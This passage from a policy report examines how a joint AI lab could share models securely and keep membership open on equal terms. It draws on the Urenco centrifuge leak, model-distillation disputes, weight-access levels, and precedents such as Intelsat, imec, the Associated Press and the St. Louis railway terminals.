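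According to Albright, Khan obtained detailed designs for two Dutch centrifuges and one German one, and information about more advanced models. He also knew which companies made the parts, and Pakistan later bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. According to a secret official report quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch source on the history of nuclear power, Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about the technology. Kernenergie in Nederland also describes the censored version given to the Dutch parliament, which said investigators couldn't prove that he had taken secrets deliberately but thought Pakistan had probably saved considerable time. Inspectors in Iran and Libya later found equipment based on Urenco's designs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

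The rule about outsiders was a good one. A Dutch report from 1979 concluded that the economics ministry would very probably have refused to approve Khan if FDO had asked. But the rule depended on FDO, a subcontractor that wanted to hire him, to ask, and Germany had no practical way to notice that a Dutch firm was giving away a German design. An AI lab whose members each vet their own staff and suppliers would have the same weakness. The lab's own security office should do the vetting, including for subcontractors.

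Karl Heinz Schaab, who worked for the German centrifuge contractor MAN until 1982, began dealing with Iraq in 1989. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* reports that a court sentenced him to five years in prison for giving Iraq classified documents. Nearly all of them had only the lowest secrecy marking or none, but prosecutors successfully argued that the collection deserved a higher one. Records of AI experiments could also be more sensitive as a collection, since a rival would learn very little from the record of one failed training run but might save years with a thousand of them.

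### Letting firms use a machine they can't look inside

Urenco's governments first responded to the Khan affair by enforcing their existing rules more strictly. According to Hansard, by October 1979 the Joint Committee had judged the rules adequate in principle and arranged closer monitoring, with regular reports from each country.

A later arrangement is more useful to an AI lab. A separate company, ETC, now holds the centrifuge technology, and Urenco and a French company each own half of ETC. ETC supplies centrifuges as "black boxes", so the companies running the plants can't see the technology inside. There are exceptions, such as for regulators who must check that a plant is safe. Four governments make sure that ETC's owners learn no more secrets than they need to run their plants safely.

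This separates owning the business from knowing how the machines work. When Urenco's owners were considering a sale in 2013, Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because governments would still control the secrets. The Dutch government wanted more protection, including the right to approve shareholders and remove their voting rights, but other shareholders warned that this would deter buyers. An AI lab could avoid that dispute by stating in its first contracts that a firm loses access when its owner changes, unless the lab approves the new owner.

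The comparison with AI is limited in an important way, because an AI developer can learn a lot from a model's answers, while a power company can't learn to build a centrifuge by studying the uranium it buys.

### What a model's answers give away

A firm without access to a model's weights can still distil it by sending it questions and training a weaker model on the best answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

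A firm that asked a joint lab's model 1,000 questions a day would collect 5,000 answers in five days, and the lab might mistake this for ordinary use.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had sent millions of requests to American models, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. When an American company blocked one route, some requests switched automatically to another.

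It's less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong.

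Chinese officials rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA (2026), *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

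The American agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether these companies broke the rules to do it. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials said at a July meeting that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

A joint lab would have some advantages over OpenAI here, because it would know who its members were and could expel them. But an open membership rule might admit a firm set up recently to resell access. The lab should therefore require every firm to prove who owns it before joining, and the contract should ban members from passing the model's answers on to other developers.

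The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. That would be a bad idea for a lab that promises equal terms, since a wrongly suspected member would get a worse product without knowing it. The lab should openly limit or suspend a suspected firm's access and let the firm appeal.

Members also want to do some kinds of distillation. A carmaker might use the lab's model to train a small one that runs inside a car. The lab could allow distillation for narrow tasks and ban it for general-purpose models, though the two would sometimes be hard to tell apart.

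### Four levels of access

A lab can let firms read its published research, use a model through an interface, work inside a secure facility, or have a copy of the model's weights. Each level of access has different risks.

| Level | What a firm can do | What could leak | Can every firm have it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published research | Read the lab's papers | Nothing the lab hasn't chosen to reveal | Yes, even non-members |
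| Interface | Ask questions and adapt a model on the lab's computers | Some of the model's abilities, and the firm's own data | Yes, after an identity check |
| Secure facility | Study experiments and models on site | Whatever visitors remember | In turns, if their staff pass vetting |
| Weights | Run and alter the model anywhere | The whole model | Only if it's safe for anyone to have |

An interface is the easiest way to serve many firms equally. It needs no extra copies of the weights, and the lab can cut off a firm that misuses it. But honest firms can lose access too, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. The lab should therefore specify in its contracts the reasons it may suspend a firm and who decides.

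A secure facility would let engineers learn from the lab's failed experiments, which might be worth more to some firms than the finished model. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) describes close in-house work as essential to managing security. But space would be limited. If there were 40 desks and 500 member firms, each firm could send one person for about a month a year. Taking turns would be fairer than letting firms send as many people as they can spare, because that would favour big firms.

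Firms that hold the weights can keep working if the lab or a government cuts off the interface. For a factory that must run without interruption, the lab could supply a sealed machine that runs the model without showing anyone the weights, much like one of ETC's black boxes. Each machine would count as another copy in the leak calculation, although a harder one to steal.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding countries, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the countries to agree. Its plan has nine likely founders, so a thief would need six parts. If each founder had an independent 1% chance of having its part stolen in a year, the chance of six or more being stolen would be less than one in ten billion. If each founder instead held a complete copy, the chance of at least one being stolen would be 8.6%.

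The smaller number is much too low. A shared flaw could expose several parts of the weights at once, and a lab normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief would do better to attack the computers running it. Splitting the weights still helps protect models in storage, and it makes it harder for one government to take the model for itself.

A rule that no member may hold a dangerous model's weights also treats all firms alike, as long as it applies to the founders too. If the founders keep copies and other members get only an interface, the founders can study and alter the model in ways the others can't, and each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

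### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights would make equal access much simpler. The lab wouldn't need an admissions process or a membership fee, and a twelve-person software firm could download the same file on the same day as a carmaker. Neither would lose the model if a government shut down the lab. The carmaker would still find it easier to run its own copy, because large models need a lot of chips. But cloud companies could compete to run the model for smaller firms.

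The main objection is that a lab that waits can still release the model later, but it can't undo a release, even if it discovers three months afterward that the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Waiting to publish a model is worthwhile only if the lab learns something in the meantime. Suppose publication would be worth €50 million a month more to firms than interface access alone, but there is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden danger that would cause €20 billion of damage if the lab published it. The expected damage is €400 million, and waiting six months costs €300 million. Waiting is worth the cost if the lab would be certain to find the danger in that time. If it had only a 50% chance of finding it, waiting would prevent just €200 million of expected damage, which is less than the delay would cost.

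Monitoring use of the interface won't reveal every danger, because people who download the model can remove the interface's guardrails. The lab should also remove the guardrails from a copy of the model and test what it can do. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, when it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible.

The risk also depends on what other developers have already published. If people can download an equally capable model elsewhere, releasing another adds little danger. A lab that trails the frontier might often be in this position. But it should compare specific abilities, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at designing viruses.

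The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposes a middle course between "all open" and "all closed". Selected experts would confidentially review the parts that would be dangerous to publish, much as legislators oversee intelligence agencies. Under Forethought's plan, releasing weights would require a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding countries. A high threshold makes sense because nobody can reverse a release. Delaying a release should need much less support, because the lab can reverse that decision the following month.

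## Which membership rules have kept shared organisations open?

A secure way to share a model doesn't help a firm that can't join the lab. Founders who would earn more without a rival, like the first three companies in the four-firm example, have a reason to promise open membership and then find fault with every applicant. Railways and newspapers faced this problem long before AI companies, and some ended up in court over it.

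### When American courts have forced ventures open

In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railway companies set up a company to buy the terminals at St. Louis, meaning the station, yards, bridges and connecting lines that trains used to enter the city or cross the Mississippi. By the time the US government sued, fourteen railways owned the company. Ten others ran to St. Louis, but the river and hills left them no practical way in except through their competitors' terminals (*United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1912).

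Any owner could veto the admission of a new one. The owners argued that this did no harm, because they took no dividends, outsiders apparently paid the same charges as owners, and no railway that applied would now be refused. But the contracts gave outsiders no right to this treatment, so the owners could end it at any time.

The government wanted to break the company up, but a single set of terminals was useful to everybody, so the Supreme Court told the owners to rewrite their agreement instead. The new agreement had to let any existing or future railway become a joint owner on equal terms with the founders. A railway that didn't want to own a share could use the terminals at a cost as close as possible to what the owners paid. A lower court would settle disputes over terms and split up the terminals if the owners didn't produce an acceptable plan.

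The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that more than 1,200 American newspapers ran together, shows how a veto can survive several reforms. At first any member could block a local competitor from joining. An Illinois court ruled against this in 1900, so AP reorganised in New York and gave members a "right of protest", which only four fifths of the whole membership could overrule. In 1942, during a government investigation, AP lowered the threshold to a majority of those voting but added a fee.

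The fee was 10% of the regular charges that AP had collected since 1900 from members publishing in the same city at the same time of day. For a new morning paper in New York it came to $1,432,142.73, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945). A paper with no competitor in AP could join for free. A fee meant to share AP's costs would have applied to every new member, so this one looks more like the fourth firm's payment to its rivals in the four-firm example.

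The Associated Press (AP) argued that newspapers could manage without it because other agencies also sold news, but the Supreme Court held that its membership rules were illegal. AP could still restrict admission, but members could no longer set conditions for admitting their own competitors, and AP had to ignore how a new member would affect competition. Its members had also appealed to press freedom. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a contest between the rights of dominant newspapers and those of readers and smaller papers.

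### When exclusion is legal

Even in the St. Louis case, the judges accepted that companies can ordinarily build terminals for their own use and keep others out, because the others can build their own. Later courts have given joint ventures more freedom to exclude competitors. In a 1985 case about a cooperative that bought office supplies, the Supreme Court held that expelling a member isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. In 1994 an appeals court let Visa, then owned by banks, refuse membership to Sears, which already had the Discover card and could compete without Visa.

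A lab like EFAI would be hard to attack on these grounds, because a firm it turned away could buy access from OpenAI or download an open-weight model. A joint lab of all five frontier companies would be much more like the St. Louis terminals, and if each member could block its own competitors from joining, the AP case would also be a problem.

European law can be stricter with a dominant company. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto. The court said that refusing access to a platform built for other firms' use can be illegal even if those firms could stay in business without it. A real threat to the platform's security could justify the refusal. EFAI is nowhere near dominant, but if it ever were, it would find it harder to refuse some firms after inviting others in.

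### What American law offers research ventures

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* gives joint research ventures two protections in antitrust lawsuits. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A venture that loses pays only for the damage it did, rather than three times as much, so a rival that proved $50 million of harm would get $50 million plus interest and legal costs instead of $150 million. According to the Department of Justice, the first protection is automatic, but the second requires the venture to register.

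To register, members have 90 days from signing their agreement to tell the government who they are and what they plan to do. They must also report any change in membership within 90 days of it. They don't have to admit anyone else. But Congress required organisations that set technical standards to be open, balance interests and offer an appeals process, probably because a standard binds firms that had no part in writing it.

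The act has an important gap for AI safety. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restrictions are needed to protect confidential information. A joint lab's safety board could halt the lab's own training run, but a promise by its members to pause work in their private labs would probably fall outside the act's protection.

Leading AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", or keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and less competition law, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of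 AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The FTC and the Department of Justice published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

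The old guidelines included what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "antitrust safety zones", where companies could expect the agencies not to challenge them. A joint research project generally qualified if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. With five companies at the frontier, two could have pooled their research because three competitors would have remained, but a project among three would have left only two and needed closer review.

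AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Department of Justice says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

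### Europe's condition for research agreements

The EU asks for more openness than the United States does, but only among firms that have already joined. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts many research agreements from the EU's ban on deals that restrict competition. To qualify, an agreement must give every party full access to the final results, including patents and know-how, as soon as they are available. Parties that contributed less may have to pay for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it.

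An agreement that includes competitors normally qualifies for the exemption only if their combined market share is 25% or less when they make it. If they later exploit the results together, the exemption continues for a set period even if their share grows. The limit doesn't apply to firms that don't compete in the products the research could improve or replace. EFAI's known private partners would have little trouble meeting it. But if the lab's results improved AI chips and Nvidia joined AMD as a partner, their combined share would be far over the limit.

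The access condition could be awkward for a lab that gives members different levels of access to its models. If the founders get a model's weights and later members get only an interface, the later members don't have full access to the result, so the agreement probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Even if no member held the weights, lawyers could argue about whether anyone had "full" access. An agreement that misses the exemption can still be legal, but the founders would have to justify it on its own merits, and a documented security reason would help.

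Neither American nor European law gives a firm a general right to join a research lab, so founders who want a lab to stay open have to write this into its rules.

### How Intelsat let ownership follow use

MacAskill and Hadshar take Intelsat, the satellite organisation, as a model for AGI. Any member state of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, could join. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States controlled it through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, which held 61% of the shares and managed the system. New members diluted everyone's share, but the rules kept the American share above half.

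Other countries accepted this because the United States had the rockets and the technology, and because the founding agreement was temporary. A permanent one replaced it in 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each member's investment share matched its share of total satellite use, with a small minimum for members that used the satellites little or not at all. All users paid the same rate for the same type of use, whether or not they owned a share.

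Suppose three founders own a system worth $400 million, and a new country joins in a year when one founder's use grows.

| | Circuits used before | Share before | Circuits used after | Share after | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder A | 500 | 50% | 500 | 40% | Receives $40 million |
| Founder B | 300 | 30% | 400 | 32% | Pays $8 million |
| Founder C | 200 | 20% | 200 | 16% | Receives $16 million |
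| Newcomer | 0 | 0% | 150 | 12% | Pays $48 million |

Founder A uses as many circuits as before but a smaller part of the total, so it sells 10 percentage points of the system to the members whose share has grown. The newcomer pays for its part of the satellites without anyone having to negotiate an entry fee, and the founders get money back for the influence they lose. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a paper from the negotiations, suggested letting countries join at any time but giving them a share only at the next annual adjustment, which would avoid recalculating everyone's share whenever a country joined.

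Votes on the board mostly followed the same shares, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. In the example, Founder A would have had 40% of the votes before the newcomer joined, despite owning half the system, and the other two would have split the 10 points above the cap equally. A big decision needed at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block it. But the board could also pass a decision if all but three governors agreed, however many votes those three had, so the largest member could not stop a nearly unanimous board. Governments also met in an assembly where each had one vote, but it dealt mainly with general policy.

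As other countries made more calls by satellite, the American share fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s. The United States didn't have to agree to each reduction, because it had already agreed to the formula.

The formula opened up Intelsat's ownership but not the satellite business. Members had to consult Intelsat before using a separate international system, to ensure that the system wouldn't do Intelsat significant economic harm. Many members were also national telephone monopolies, which could make it hard for private satellite companies to win customers in their countries. American competitors complained, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that pressed Intelsat to privatise. In July 2001 it became an ordinary company, with its former members as shareholders. Private equity firms bought it less than four years later. A small intergovernmental body remains to make sure poorer countries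 still get service.

An AI lab could copy the annual reset, but it would need a different way to value what newcomers are buying. A satellite's cost, minus wear and tear, is a reasonable guide to its value. But a lab that wrote off each model over two years would, by its fifth year, have its first models on the books at almost nothing, even if the lessons from building them were still saving it millions. A firm that joined then would get those lessons nearly free, and the founders would regret joining early.

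Allocating votes by use has another drawback for AI, because the members that rely most on a model would have both the most votes and the most to lose if the lab switched it off. That wouldn't matter much for decisions about prices or new computers, but it would make voting by use a bad way to decide whether to stop a dangerous model.

### How imec gets rivals to share

Intelsat's members were mostly telephone companies in different countries, so they rarely competed for the same customers. The Flemish government founded imec, a non-profit chip research centre in Leuven, Belgium, in 1984. It has worked with Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which is harder because they compete with each other to make the world's most advanced chips.

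A company pays a yearly fee to join an imec research programme, for example on a new type of transistor, and can send its engineers to Leuven to work on it. imec owns some of the results and licenses them to all the programme's partners. It shares ownership of others with the partner whose engineers helped produce them. A company can also pay for separate work and keep those results private. This lets competitors share the expensive early research without having to share the improvements that distinguish their products.

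A company that joins imec late pays for access to its existing knowledge as well as for new research. Suppose ten companies have each paid €4 million a year for three years. If an eleventh pays €12 million to enter and then the same yearly fee, it has paid as much as the others. But it had the advantage of waiting to see whether the programme would work, so the lab might reasonably charge it a little more.

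imec's partners don't own it, and they don't vote on whom it admits. In the four-firm example, the founders decided on entry and lost money when a competitor came in. imec gets another fee when a competitor comes in, and can use it for research that benefits the existing partners too. If it admitted so many rivals that the best partners left, it would lose more than it gained, so it can't ignore them completely. But one company's fear of one competitor doesn't settle the matter.

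imec's openness has limits. It doesn't publish its fees, so outsiders can't check whether two companies have paid the same for the same rights. It has also cut back sharply on work with Chinese companies as governments have tightened controls on chip technology. And much of its research is years away from a finished product, which gives rivals time to develop their own versions. An AI company can use a new training method within months, so the early research is worth more to its competitors and is harder to share.

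### Why "fair" terms lead to disputes

Many proposals for shared technology promise "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The phrase comes mainly from technical standards. A phone must use thousands of patented inventions to connect to a 5G network, and the patents' owners could demand huge sums once everyone depends on the standard. Standards bodies therefore usually ask patent owners to promise FRAND licences before adopting their technology.

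A promise to license patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms gives a company the right to a licence but doesn't set the price. Motorola made this promise for its Wi-Fi and video patents, then asked Microsoft for royalties that Microsoft said would cost it more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge applied the same promise and set the royalties at about $1.8 million a year.

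Companies that agree on a royalty percentage can still disagree about which price it applies to. A 1% royalty is 50 cents on a €50 modem but €400 on the €40,000 car that contains it. The patent owner will say that the modem's connection makes the whole car more valuable, and the carmaker will say that the patent is unrelated to parts such as the seats.

The word "non-discriminatory" is no clearer. Huawei argued in the British courts that it should pay the patent company Unwired Planet no more than Samsung did. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2020, ruling that the patent owner had to offer every company a fair price but didn't have to match the best deal it had given anyone.

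A joint lab that promised only "fair" terms would invite the same arguments. It could avoid most of them by publishing a price or a formula and giving members in the same position the same discounts. Some disputes would remain, especially over contributions in kind such as AMD's chips, so the founders should name an arbitrator before anyone joins. In St. Louis, a court had to settle disputes because the railways hadn't agreed on anyone else to do it.

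### How firms get time on Europe's public AI computers

The EU already offers companies computing power under published rules. By late 2025 it had selected 19 "AI Factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with help for the firms that use it. A firm applies for one of several kinds of access, depending on how much computing it needs.

| Type of access | GPU hours | Value at €2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
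| Playground | Up to 5,000 | Up to €10,000 |
| Fast lane | Up to 50,000 | Up to €100,000 |
| Large scale | More than 50,000 | More than €100,000 |

Small applications get a quick check, and large ones get a fuller review. Startups and small companies in the EU and participating countries can use the machines for innovation free of charge, but large companies generally have to pay for commercial work. This deliberate difference in price has roughly the same effect as a membership fee based on revenue, but nobody has to calculate the fee.

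Small firms have used these machines for serious projects. In 2024 the EU held a competition for startups that wanted to train large AI models. Lingua Custodia from France, Multiverse Computing from Spain, Tilde from Latvia and Unbabel from Portugal each won 2 million hours on supercomputers in Finland and Italy. Tilde used its hours to train TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that specialises in European languages. At €2 an hour, each prize was worth about €4 million, which is more than many startups could have spent but only about a week of EFAI's planned allotment.

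This kind of access is easier to keep open than membership of a lab. A firm that gets 50,000 hours of machine time doesn't see anyone else's research, and it has no vote that could hurt a competitor. But when the hours run out it has to apply again, and it may lose to a better proposal.

### One rule for everyone, with different rights

The organisations that stayed open each applied one rule to all their members, but members' rights differed according to what they paid, how much they used or what they needed.

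| | Who could take part | What rights depended on | Who decided on entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. Louis terminals after 1912 | Any railway | Whether it chose to own a share or only use the terminals | The owners, with appeal to a court |
| Intelsat | Any state in the UN's communications agency | Use of the satellites | The founding treaty |
| imec | Companies that pay for a programme | The programmes joined and any private work | imec |
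| EU AI Factories | Eligible European users | Project size and type of user | The EU body that runs the programme |

None of these organisations let a single competitor veto an applicant. A good test of a new lab's rules is whether a firm that joins in the fifth year could get the same rights as a founder by paying and doing the same things. An Intelsat member could, because its share was based on its use, regardless of when it joined. A lab that gives its first seven members permanent extra votes fails the test.

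Tying rights to contributions works only if everyone is allowed to contribute. AP gave its members an extra vote for every $25 of its bonds they held, but it restricted how many bonds each member could buy. In 1942, 99 of its 1,247 members held more than half of the bonds, and bondholders' votes controlled the choice of directors.

EFAI could have a similar problem if it used the state-aid exemption that favours companies helping to pay for a facility, because a newcomer can't help pay for construction once the facility is built. The founders could solve this by letting newcomers buy part of an existing partner's contribution, much as Intelsat's newcomers bought part of the satellites.

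A lab can require security clearance and still be open to firms on equal terms, as long as the founders' engineers have to pass the same vetting as everyone else's. Intelsat did something similar with ground stations, which had to meet general technical rules before they could connect to its satellites.

### Who the conditions leave out

A condition that applies to everyone can still exclude most of them. In Intelsat's early years, a country could join for a small minimum share, but a standard ground station had a dish about 30 metres wide and cost millions of dollars. Many poor countries could barely use the system they had joined until Intelsat approved smaller stations.

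Security rules could do the same to small AI firms. Suppose a secure office and vetted staff cost €500,000 a year. That is 0.001% of sales for a carmaker with annual sales of €50 billion, but 17% for a software firm with sales of €3 million. Basing the membership fee on revenue wouldn't help the smaller firm much, because its main expense would be security.

Small firms could share the cost of a secure office. If twenty used the same one, each would pay €25,000, less than 1% of the software firm's sales. Intelsat's small members could vote through a shared governor. Two or more could qualify for one by combining their shares, and five or more from the same region could get one however small their combined share was, although only five such regional groups could have a seat at once. A lab could likewise let groups of small firms choose a joint representative.

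Foreign firms have a harder problem that sharing costs can't fix, because a company can improve its security but can't easily change which government has power over it. Some exclusions on these grounds will be justified, since a government may be able to force a company based in its country to hand over what it has learned. But excluding a foreign company also benefits members that compete with it. SEMATECH at first excluded all foreign chip makers, then admitted some when it needed them.

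A lab could limit this problem by restricting foreign firms' access only to material that could be stolen. A Korean manufacturer might use models through the interface on the same terms as a German one but have no access to the lab's training records. For access beyond the interface, the lab would need to publish which countries' firms it won't clear and why, and let someone other than the members review the list. Otherwise a firm could spend a year and several hundred thousand euros on an application the lab would never have approved.
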